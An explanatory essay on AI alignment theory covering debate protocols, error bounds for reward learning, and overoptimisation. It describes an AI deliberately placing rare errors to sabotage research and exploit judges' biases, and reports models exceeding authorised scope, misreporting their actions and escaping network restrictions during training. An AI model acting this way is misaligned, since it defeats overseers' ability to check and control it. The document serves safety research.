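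Debate could fail in several ways. An experienced researcher's hunch may be right even if nobody can argue for it step by step. A false claim can survive if a debater uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, because each judge sees only a single line. Judges may also make systematic mistakes, which more training does not average out. In practice, a model would simulate the judges most of the time, so the developer also has to show that the simulation is faithful.

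The experiment in the original debate paper illustrates how much the judge matters. Two players see a handwritten digit, and the judge, a neural network, sees only the few pixels they reveal. One player argues for the correct digit and the other commits to a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels, which they cannot fake, and the judge decides which of the two is more likely.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Images on which the honest player won |
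|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

Instead of training the players, Irving and colleagues had each one search 10,000 possible continuations per move with full access to the judge, which approximates optimal play. The remaining 11.1% of images with six pixels are therefore mostly cases in which the judge can be fooled even when the honest player plays well, and training the players for longer wouldn't fix them. In most successful lies, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player couldn't prove that part of an 8 was missing. The rules also matter, since the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

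Results with language are mixed. Buhl and colleagues report that debate improved judges' accuracy in several experiments from 2023 and 2024 where the debaters had information the judge lacked. The gains haven't carried over to settings where the judge has the same information or nearly so. That is a problem for the theory, because debate is meant to work when the systems reason better than the judge, not only when they have read a document the judge hasn't.

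In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported that training language models against each other to win debates made judges more accurate. But most experiments have used the same reading dataset and simple debates with few levels, so they don't test the recursion that the theorems depend on. Buhl and colleagues still list as an open question whether training reliably reaches equilibrium.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested how verdicts change when debaters exploit the judge's biases. The study generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side tried to exploit a bias through a style of argument that used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on an early impression. Each of 369 participants judged one debate, with a bonus for naming the right culprit. The styles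 moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

If an honest debater would otherwise win 55% of the time, a shift of that size against it would leave it with 46%, and training would then reward lying. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, which selects for effective manipulation. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the padding or the fallacies. On the other hand, no model was trained to manipulate, and a trained debater might find tricks that work better than these four.

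Researchers at UK AISI propose replacing the assumption that judges are unbiased with a weaker one, that judges are wrong on some unknown small share of questions. They would also change the protocol so that it reports uncertainty if errors on that share could reverse the answer. A developer would still have to justify the size of the share.

### Keeping the error rate steady

A system that is honest in training may not stay honest in deployment, because it may meet new kinds of questions or may have behaved well only while being trained. For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training. The developer uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, and updates the system every $k$ decisions. This suits a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

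The bound behind this comes from online gradient descent. Let $v_t$ be the system's weights at decision $t$, and let $u$ be the weights of an aligned system. Suppose that the loss $l_t$ from each decision is a convex function of the weights with slope at most $G$, and that no two permitted settings of the weights are more than $D$ apart. After each decision, training moves the weights by a step of size $s$ against the slope $g_t$. Then

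$$\lVert v_{t+1}-u\rVert^2\le\lVert v_t-u\rVert^2-2s\,g_t\cdot(v_t-u)+s^2G^2.$$

Because the loss is convex, $l_t(v_t)-l_t(u)$ is at most $g_t\cdot(v_t-u)$. Summing over $T$ decisions cancels all the distances except the first and last, so the total extra loss is at most $D^2/(2s)+sTG^2/2$. With the best step size, $s=D/(G\sqrt T)$, this bound equals $DG\sqrt T$.

If updates come only every $k$ decisions, each block of $k$ decisions counts as one large decision with slope up to $kG$. There are $T/k$ blocks, so the bound becomes $DG\sqrt{kT}$. If $G$ grows in proportion to $\rho$, the most that a single decision can lose, the total loss is of order $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. This is never more than $\rho k\sqrt T$, the order that Buhl and colleagues give.

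Suppose a bad decision costs at most \$100, the developer updates the system every 100 decisions, and the other constants are 1. Over a million decisions, the stated bound of $\rho k\sqrt T$ is \$10 million, or \$10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound per decision falls to \$1. If one decision could cost a billion dollars, the bound would be useless, because the system might make that decision before the first update.

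The bound also assumes a perfect training signal. If debate misjudges a share $\varepsilon'$ of decisions, each can cost up to $\rho$, which adds $\rho\varepsilon'T$ to the bound. With $\varepsilon'=0.1\%$, this adds 10 cents per decision, which further training cannot reduce.

Convexity is the least realistic assumption, since a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect frequent updates to help, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for a real language model. A developer would also need evidence that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the system.

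### Errors that a system places

An error rate of 0.1% can be enough for sabotage if the system chooses which actions to get wrong. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions to produce a research paper, and sabotaging the paper without being noticed requires eight particular actions to go wrong. At 0.1%, about ten actions go wrong. If the errors are random and independent, the chance that they include all eight is $0.001^8$, or $10^{-24}$. If the system chooses which ten to get wrong, it can include all eight.

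Learning theory usually treats errors as randomly distributed, but UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a system that controls its errors. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible. Their fourth claim then holds only if the number of bad actions needed for a disaster, $Z$, is larger than the number the system can get away with.

With $Z=8$ and an error rate of 0.01%, the agent can get away with an average of one bad action per paper. If errors are independent, the number reaches eight in about one of every 100,000 papers. But debate only guarantees an average error rate over all questions. At 0.01%, that allows 1,000 errors across 1,000 papers, and a system could make all of them in one paper while behaving perfectly on the other 999.

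The deployment plan tries to make this difficult. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which the developer resets everything so that different runs can't coordinate. A checking model then debates the finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of exposing a false paper, ten debates would miss about one false paper in 1,000, but if the debates share a blind spot, they will all miss the same paper.

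Only the arithmetic here is proven, and the value of $Z$ would have to come from experts' judgement about how sabotage might work. $Z$ can also fall over time, since training during deployment may make the system more capable. Buhl and colleagues add that a system could do damage slowly through statements that are true but slightly misleading, none of which would count as an error.

### Objections to the approach

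The argument works only if all four claims are true. If a developer were 80% confident in each, and the claims were independent, the chance that all four are true would be 41%. Buhl and colleagues would combine the argument with tests of the system's behaviour and analysis of its internals, so that each could cover for flaws in the others. This helps only if the different arguments don't fail for the same reason. For example, a system that withholds its best play in training could also hide bad behaviour in tests.

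One commenter on UK AISI's research plan doesn't expect debate to work, but thinks its subproblems, such as exploration hacking and systematic human error, are worth solving for any method that trains on human feedback. That seems right. A proof that debate is honest at equilibrium is of little use if training doesn't reach that equilibrium, but every scheme that relies on rewards has this problem.

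Accuracy may also be the wrong target, because many research questions have no answer that anyone can establish. For those, the developer would want the system's best guess, clearly labelled as a guess, which the current theorems don't guarantee. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, includes finding a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness.

The most serious limit is the low-stakes condition. Buhl and colleagues accept that it probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. They hope that early systems under tight restrictions could do useful safety research before more dangerous ones arrive, and that similar methods could later screen proposed actions before a system takes them. Screening would prevent some harm that an update after the fact can't undo, but a harmful action would still get through if the debate led to the wrong verdict.

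## How far from the limit real training stops

The debate theorem holds only close to equilibrium, and no developer can measure how far a real run is from it. For inverse reinforcement learning, learning from comparisons and policy optimisation, researchers have worked out how much data or how many training steps it takes to get within a stated distance of the limit. Many of these amounts are far more than any developer could supply. Those that look feasible depend on quantities that nobody has measured for a large model.

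### Demonstrations

Unlimited demonstrations leave a whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, so that set is the natural target when the data are finite. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data it takes to estimate the set in an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and tasks of $H$ steps. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the observer may query the environment and the demonstrator in any state, which is the most convenient way to collect data. The estimate counts as accurate if every reward in the estimated set is within $\varepsilon$ of some reward in the true set, and the other way round. In the hardest environments, any method that achieves this with probability $1-\delta$ needs a number of queries of order

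$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big).$$

Querying everything equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors.

Most of these queries are needed to learn how the environment works. After $n$ queries of one action in one state, the estimated distribution over the $S$ possible next states has a total error of roughly $\sqrt{S/n}$. That error is multiplied by the value of the remaining steps, which can be as large as $H$, so an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes about $SH^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries for each combination of state, action and step. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a million queries for each of 4,000 combinations, or 4 billion in total. With 1,000 states, the total is 400 billion. If a state is a prompt of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ states.

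Restricting the set of possible rewards can make them harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues proved that if rewards depend only on the state, an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can move the estimated set of rewards by 1 or more. Suppose a person chooses between a bus that goes to B 50.1% of the time and one that goes there exactly half the time. Both go to C otherwise. The person takes the first bus, so B must be at least as good as C. An observer who estimates 49.9% for that bus concludes that C is at least as good as B. The observer needs about 680,000 rides to have a 95% chance of estimating a figure above 50%, and would need 100 times as many if the true figure were 50.01%.

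Researchers usually cope with many states by assuming that a few features describe them. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that even when rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features, the number of expert samples needed still grows at least in proportion to the number of states. The features don't connect the expert's choice in one state to the choice in another, so the observer has to learn what the expert does in each state. If the observer already knows the expert's policy, the amount of data needed no longer depends on the number of states.

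Lazzati and colleagues also found an approach that needs less data than estimating the whole set of compatible rewards. Their algorithm takes a given reward, measures how far the expert's policy falls short of the best policy under that reward, and classifies the reward as compatible with the demonstrations or not. In linear environments, the amount of data this requires doesn't depend on the number of states. But the algorithm can only classify rewards that somebody proposes, and it will accept many that conflict with one another, because the demonstrations still don't determine a single reward.

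These results assume the observer can experiment. With only a fixed set of recordings, the number of samples needed also depends on what the recordings contain. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) reports a 2023 upper bound of order $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ for this case, where $C^*$ grows when the data rarely visit the states that matter. In the example with 100 states and ten steps, that is 10 billion samples if $C^*=1$ and a trillion if $C^*=100$. If the recordings never visit a state, no number of them is enough. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes offline work that therefore approximates the true set of rewards with a smaller set and a larger one, which bracket it as tightly as the data allow. If a commuter always takes the same road, for example, the smaller set contains rewards that explain this whatever the other roads are like, and the larger set also contains rewards that explain it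 only if the other roads are slow.

Small errors in an estimated policy can also become large errors in the recovered reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a bound on the reward error in which the error in the estimated log-probabilities is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and by coverage factors. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first factor alone can turn a log-probability error of 0.01 into a reward error of 1.

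### Labels

Comparisons look much cheaper. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their bound on the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences, over the pairs that raters compared, is

$$\frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{2+e^{-b}+e^{b}},$$

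apart from a small regularisation term. Here $b$ is a bound on the size of any reward and $C$ is a constant. With 768 features, a million labels, $b=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $0.14\,C$. The neural-network bound of Sun and colleagues needed about $10^{58}$ times as many labels just to halve itself with that many features, so the linear assumption is doing nearly all the work.

The factor $\kappa$ raises the number of labels needed when rewards can be large. When one answer is much better than the other, nearly every rater picks it, so another vote gives little information about how much better it is. If rewards can be as large as 5 instead of 1, the bound requires about 870 times as many labels for the same accuracy. If they can be as large as 10, it requires 19 million times as many as for 1.

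*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) bounds the shortfall of the trained policy itself, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ regardless of the number of features, provided that the data cover the features well. The paper acknowledges that its assumption of linear rewards may hide risks when human preferences are complex.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a bound with every constant filled in. They study raters who give each answer a numerical score, several answers to a prompt. A developer can fit the scores directly, or fit the differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose there are $N_x$ prompts and $N$ scores in total, all rewards and fitted values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise in a score has variance $\sigma^2$. With $|\mathcal F|$ candidate reward functions, the mean squared error from fitting differences is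 at most

$$\frac83\Big(\frac{7}{N_x}+\frac{12\sigma^2+8}{N}\Big)\log\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

The error here ignores any amount added equally to all answers to a prompt.

With a million candidates, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $\delta=0.05$, a budget of 40,000 scores gives these results:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Bound on root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.21 |
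| 20,000 | 2 | 0.17 |

Extra answers to the same prompt can't replace new prompts, so a developer who reports only the total number of ratings leaves out the most important figure, the number of distinct prompts.

Fitting the scores directly adds a term to the error bound that no amount of data removes. Suppose raters take half a point off every answer about a topic they dislike and add half a point to every answer about a topic they like, and no candidate reward function can express this. The misspecification error is then as large as 0.25, and the bound for direct fitting never falls below twice that. Fitting the difference between the scores of two answers on the same topic cancels the half point, because it shifts both scores equally. Lee and colleagues found that neither method is always better with linear rewards, since differences can be noisier when the misspecification is small.

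### A small error and a large loss

All of these error bounds apply to the data that raters saw, and they don't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues proved this by constructing a problem with four answers. The reward model's error on the compared pairs goes to zero as $n$ grows, but at every $n$ above 1, the policy that always picks the answer with the highest fitted reward does at least 0.1 worse on average than the best policy.

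A gap like this can arise from errors on rare answers. Suppose a reward model scores every answer to a prompt correctly except for one rare kind, which is worth 0 but scores 1. The best of the other answers is worth 0.95. If the rare kind makes up one in a million training answers, the model's root-mean-square error is 0.001, and a test on 10,000 fresh answers has a 99% chance of containing none of them. But a policy that maximises the learned reward produces only the rare kind, so its true reward is 0.95 below the best possible.

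A smaller training error would not rule this out, because the strange kind could be rarer still. If it has probability $q$ in the data, the root-mean-square error is only $\sqrt q$. A low enough error does guarantee a small loss when every answer has some minimum probability. If that minimum is $q$, a root-mean-square error of $e$ implies an error of at most $e/\sqrt q$ on any single answer, and the policy loses at most twice that. For a long answer with a probability of $10^{-100}$ in the data, the training error would have to be below about $10^{-50}$.

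*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mismatch in terms of weights. A developer fits the reward model on answers from the reference model, but optimisation with a KL penalty then reweights each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With a penalty coefficient of 1, if one answer scores 5 points higher than another, its weight relative to the other becomes 148 times what it was in training.

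Zhu and colleagues' remedy applies the caution of the pessimistic agents to rewards. Their algorithm values each policy by the least favourable reward function among those that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The strange answers would lose out, since some well-fitting reward function scores them badly. The resulting loss shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$ if the data cover the best policy's answers, even if they don't cover everything else. No method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. However, Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm may not be directly usable for a neural network.

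*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that a developer who trains with a KL penalty can do without pessimism and needs a number of labels that grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. This is compatible with the point above because the penalty stops the policy from moving all its probability onto one strange answer. The paper's offline guarantee also contains a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the policies of interest produce a pair of answers to how often the data contain that pair. If an answer makes up half of a policy's output and 0.1% of the data, the ratio for a pair of such answers is 250,000, and if the data lack the answer, the ratio is infinite.

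### Constants that nobody has for a large model

A developer would need several missing numbers to apply these bounds to a language model. Zhu and colleagues leave $C$ unspecified. Their analysis also treats the features as fixed, but developers can train the whole network along with the reward, in which case $d$ has no clear value. The bounds also depend exponentially on the largest true reward, which is unknown because the true reward itself is unknown.

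Tang and colleagues point out that even the reward model's error on its own training distribution is usually unobservable. That error is the gap between the model's score and the true score, but preference labels record only which answer a rater picked.

Their bound multiplies this error by a coverage factor, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. The quantity $1+\chi^2$ is the average, over the trained model's answers, of how many times more probable each answer is than it was in the reward model's data. The logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms, which is the KL divergence, so the factor is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or 148 at 10 nats. If the reward model's error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative by the time the model has moved 4.6 nats from the data. A developer can estimate the KL divergence fairly well by sampling, but this gives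 only a minimum for the factor, because the average can depend on answers too rare to appear in the sample.

None of this shows that reward models are bad. It shows that when one works, the evidence comes from trying it.

### Training steps

The same question applies to computation. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. In the softmax version, each action in each state has a parameter, and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) recount in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that earlier work had proved this method converges to the best policy in any environment small enough to list in a table. A later result showed that the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward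 grows as $1/\varepsilon$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the environment and the training run.

Li and colleagues proved that this factor can be enormous. They constructed environments with at most three actions per state in which softmax policy gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,S^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps before its average shortfall drops to 0.07, where $\eta$ is the step size and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The method starts from a uniform policy and computes every gradient exactly, so neither a bad start nor noisy data is to blame.

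The slowness starts with a simple property of the softmax. The gradient for an action is proportional to the action's probability, so a policy learns very slowly about an action it hardly ever takes. For two actions whose rewards differ by 1 and a step size of 0.1, the log odds of the better action rise by $0.2\,p(1-p)$ per step, where $p$ is its probability. Adding up the steps gives:

| Starting probability of the better action | Steps until it reaches 90% |
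|---|---|
| 50% | 66 |
| 1% | 610 |
| 0.01% | 50,000 |
| One in a million | 5 million |

A long task can push the probability of a good action this low. If an early action pays off only when later steps go well, it looks bad while those steps are still done poorly, and training makes it rarer. Once the later steps improve, training has to raise the action's probability again from a tiny value. Li and colleagues constructed a chain of states in which each state takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. If one state takes 10,000 training steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least roughly a million, a billion and 30 trillion.

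This is a worst case in a purpose-built environment. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the small gradients, takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps in tabular problems, regardless of the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.07$ and a constant of 1, that is about 143,000 steps. Li and colleagues note that widely used algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation build on this variant. But this bound also assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state, and language model training has neither. A developer therefore can't use a convergence proof for the tabular method to tell whether a particular run has gone on long enough.

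### Theorems about optimal policies

Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk describe what an optimal policy would do. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the power-seeking theorems, which show that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open. Suppose an agent can switch itself off or enter a room that leads to three other outcomes, and the rewards of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal policy avoids the off switch for three quarters of reward functions.

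A trained policy can be far from that optimum. Suppose entering the room earns 1 more reward than staying out, and the model enters one time in a million when training begins. With the step size used above, it still enters about one time in a million after 100,000 steps. The model's behaviour after training depends on where it started. Another model that starts out avoiding the off switch could keep avoiding it even though switching off earns more reward.

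Turner later cautioned against using the theorems to predict what trained systems will do, because training doesn't generally produce optimal policies. He and Prasad Tadepalli also extended the result to a wider class of decision procedures, so the tendency doesn't depend on exact optimality. The theorem alone doesn't establish whether a given training process belongs to that class.

The gap between the limit and real training also weakens the reassuring results, though people tend to notice it mainly in theorems whose conclusions they dislike. If the fact that an optimal policy would resist shutdown doesn't show that a trained model will, then the fact that debate has an honest equilibrium doesn't show that a model trained by debate will tell the truth.

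Some theorems allow for training that stops short of the optimum by covering every policy within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for models that learn a proxy goal which mostly matched the intended one during training. Suppose the two goals differ in 0.1% of training situations, and pursuing the proxy there loses the full reward of 1. The policy then loses 0.001 on average, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ it counts as approximately optimal. If training instead minimises the largest regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy) in any situation, the same policy has a regret of 1, far above $\varepsilon$. The paper proves that approximately minimising the largest regret rules out the wrong goal, while approximately maximising average reward doesn't. Such theorems are more useful than ones that cover only the exact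 optimum, but a developer still has to show that training came within $\varepsilon$.

### What tests of a finished model certify

Testing avoids many of these difficulties because it measures the model that training actually produced, however far from any limit the run stopped. Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.03%. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.03%. That bound still allows anywhere from zero to 300,000 expected failures in a billion similar actions. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the failure rate would expect about 100,000. To lower the upper bound to one expected failure in a billion actions, the developer would need 3 billion trials without a failure.

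If the 10,000 trials are 100 scenarios with 100 trivial variations each, they may provide little more information than 100 trials, which would raise the upper limit to 3%.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. A model with a failure rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 trials. If a developer builds 20 such versions and releases the first one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Doubling the number of trials per version to about 20,000 brings this back to 5%. The number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, and Tang and colleagues found the same for choosing among training checkpoints. Their bound on the sampling error rises by about 38% when a developer picks the best of 100 checkpoints using the same test data.

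Failures are easier to establish than their absence. If a model oversteps its instructions in 5% of tasks, 59 trials are enough to see it happen at least once with 95% probability. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports UK AISI tests of whether OpenAI's models would attack software suppliers outside the authorised scope of a simulated exercise. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The still older GPT-5.5 completed none, but it had fewer runs. If it had 40, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 7.2%, so the absence of attacks wouldn't be enough to show that it was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The 29.2% is clear evidence about GPT-6 Astra in these conditions, which differ from normal use. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and AISI cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a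 simulation could have affected its behaviour.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after its own tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

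OpenAI judged one model against a standard and against its predecessor. It didn't need to know whether its training method would produce an obedient model with unlimited data, and proof that it would do so would not have changed the test results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against staying within bounds. If more training makes a model more persistent, a run that gets closer to the optimum of its reward could do worse on the tests used to decide its release.

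A release test comes after training, however, and a model can do damage before then. Mint also describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

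## Stopping short of convergence on purpose

Developers have a reason not to reach the optimum of a proxy reward if getting closer to it can make the model worse. Overoptimisation is training past the point where raising the proxy reward stops raising the true reward. Developers try to avoid it with a KL penalty, which changes the objective so that its best policy lies nearer to the reference model, or with early stopping, which leaves the objective unchanged and ends the run before the policy reaches the optimum.

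### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ the proxy reward and $\tau$ the weight of the penalty. The developer maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\tau\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$ and rescaling:

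$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\tau\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\tau\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. By the same formula, an unfinished run's shortfall is $\tau$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. In the earlier example with two answers and $\tau=0.5$, the run that stopped at 70% was 0.116 nats from the optimum, which accounts for its shortfall of 0.058.

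Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. A is ordinary, B is better, and C is a rare, harmful answer that the reward model badly overrates.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| True reward | 1 | 2 | −10 |

At $\tau=1$, the three products of reference probability and $e^{r}$ are 2.45, 0.74 and 2.20. They sum to 5.39, so the optimal policy gives answer C 41% of the time.

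| Policy | Probability of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Optimum at $\tau=5$ | 0.06% | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Optimum at $\tau=2$ | 0.84% | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Optimum at $\tau=1$ | 41% | 4.82 | −3.36 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at about 1.115, near $\tau=3.7$, and then collapses. The collapse is sudden because the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\tau}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their proxy rewards. For C over A, this factor is 6 at $\tau=5$, 90 at $\tau=2$ and 8,100 at $\tau=1$.

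A penalty strong enough to suppress C also suppresses B. If the reward model scored C correctly, the optimum at $\tau=1$ would have a true reward of 1.23, well above the true reward that any penalty strength can achieve with the wrong score.

In real training, developers estimate the penalty from sampled answers, and they often cap the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to stop rare samples from destabilising the run. Tang and colleagues show that raising the cap makes the estimate noisier, while lowering it moves the objective further from the intended one. In the example, the optimum under the exact penalty at $\tau=1.5$ has a true reward of 0.78. With a cap of 5, the penalty on C stops growing once C's probability passes 1.5%. The optimum then gives answer C 85% of the time, for a true reward of −8.3.

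### Where an unfinished run stops

Early stopping can give the same policy as a penalty, depending on the path training takes. For a single prompt with a separate parameter for each answer, each step of natural policy gradient multiplies every probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size. After $k$ steps without a penalty, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\eta r(y)}$, which is the penalised optimum for $\tau=1/(k\eta)$. With a step size of 0.1, stopping after 2, 5 or 10 steps gives the policies in the table.

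Ordinary softmax policy gradient takes a different path because it learns slowly about answers it rarely gives. With the same step size and exact gradients, it gives answer B 99% of the time after about 600 steps. By then C's probability has fallen to about 0.003%, and the true reward is 1.99. C takes over only after roughly 240,000 steps, and the true reward then falls toward −10. A developer who stopped training anywhere between those two points would do far better than with any KL penalty.

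This advantage depends on each answer having its own parameter. In a language model, all answers share the same weights, so learning to favour one overrated answer can also make similar ones more likely. The example still shows that distance from the reference is a poor measure of harm. The policy that mostly answers B is 2.2 nats from the reference model and has a true reward of 1.99, while the penalised optimum at $\tau=1$ is 3.1 nats away and has a true reward of −3.36.

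A run with a weak penalty may also stop far from its optimum unintentionally. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) cites a result by Xie and colleagues that a learner that explores only through its own random sampling can need a number of samples exponential in $1/\tau$.

### The peak in true reward

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation date from 2022 and were published in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have been very expensive because fitting curves takes many measurements of small differences. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy, with either reinforcement learning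 or best-of-$N$ sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the fitted curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and change smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ for best-of-$N$ and $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The second peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, it lies at a KL divergence of 106 nats, but if $b=0.35$ it lies at 41. A developer would therefore need accurate estimates of both coefficients, which requires measurements of the gold reward.

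Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point and hardly at all on the penalty, which made runs settle earlier on the same curve. The penalty worked much like early stopping in their setup, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. They add in their summary post that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$N$ for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another.

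*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Smaller models and models with tighter KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

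*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of labels. Labels are what a developer can most easily buy more of, so their curves are of limited use for planning.

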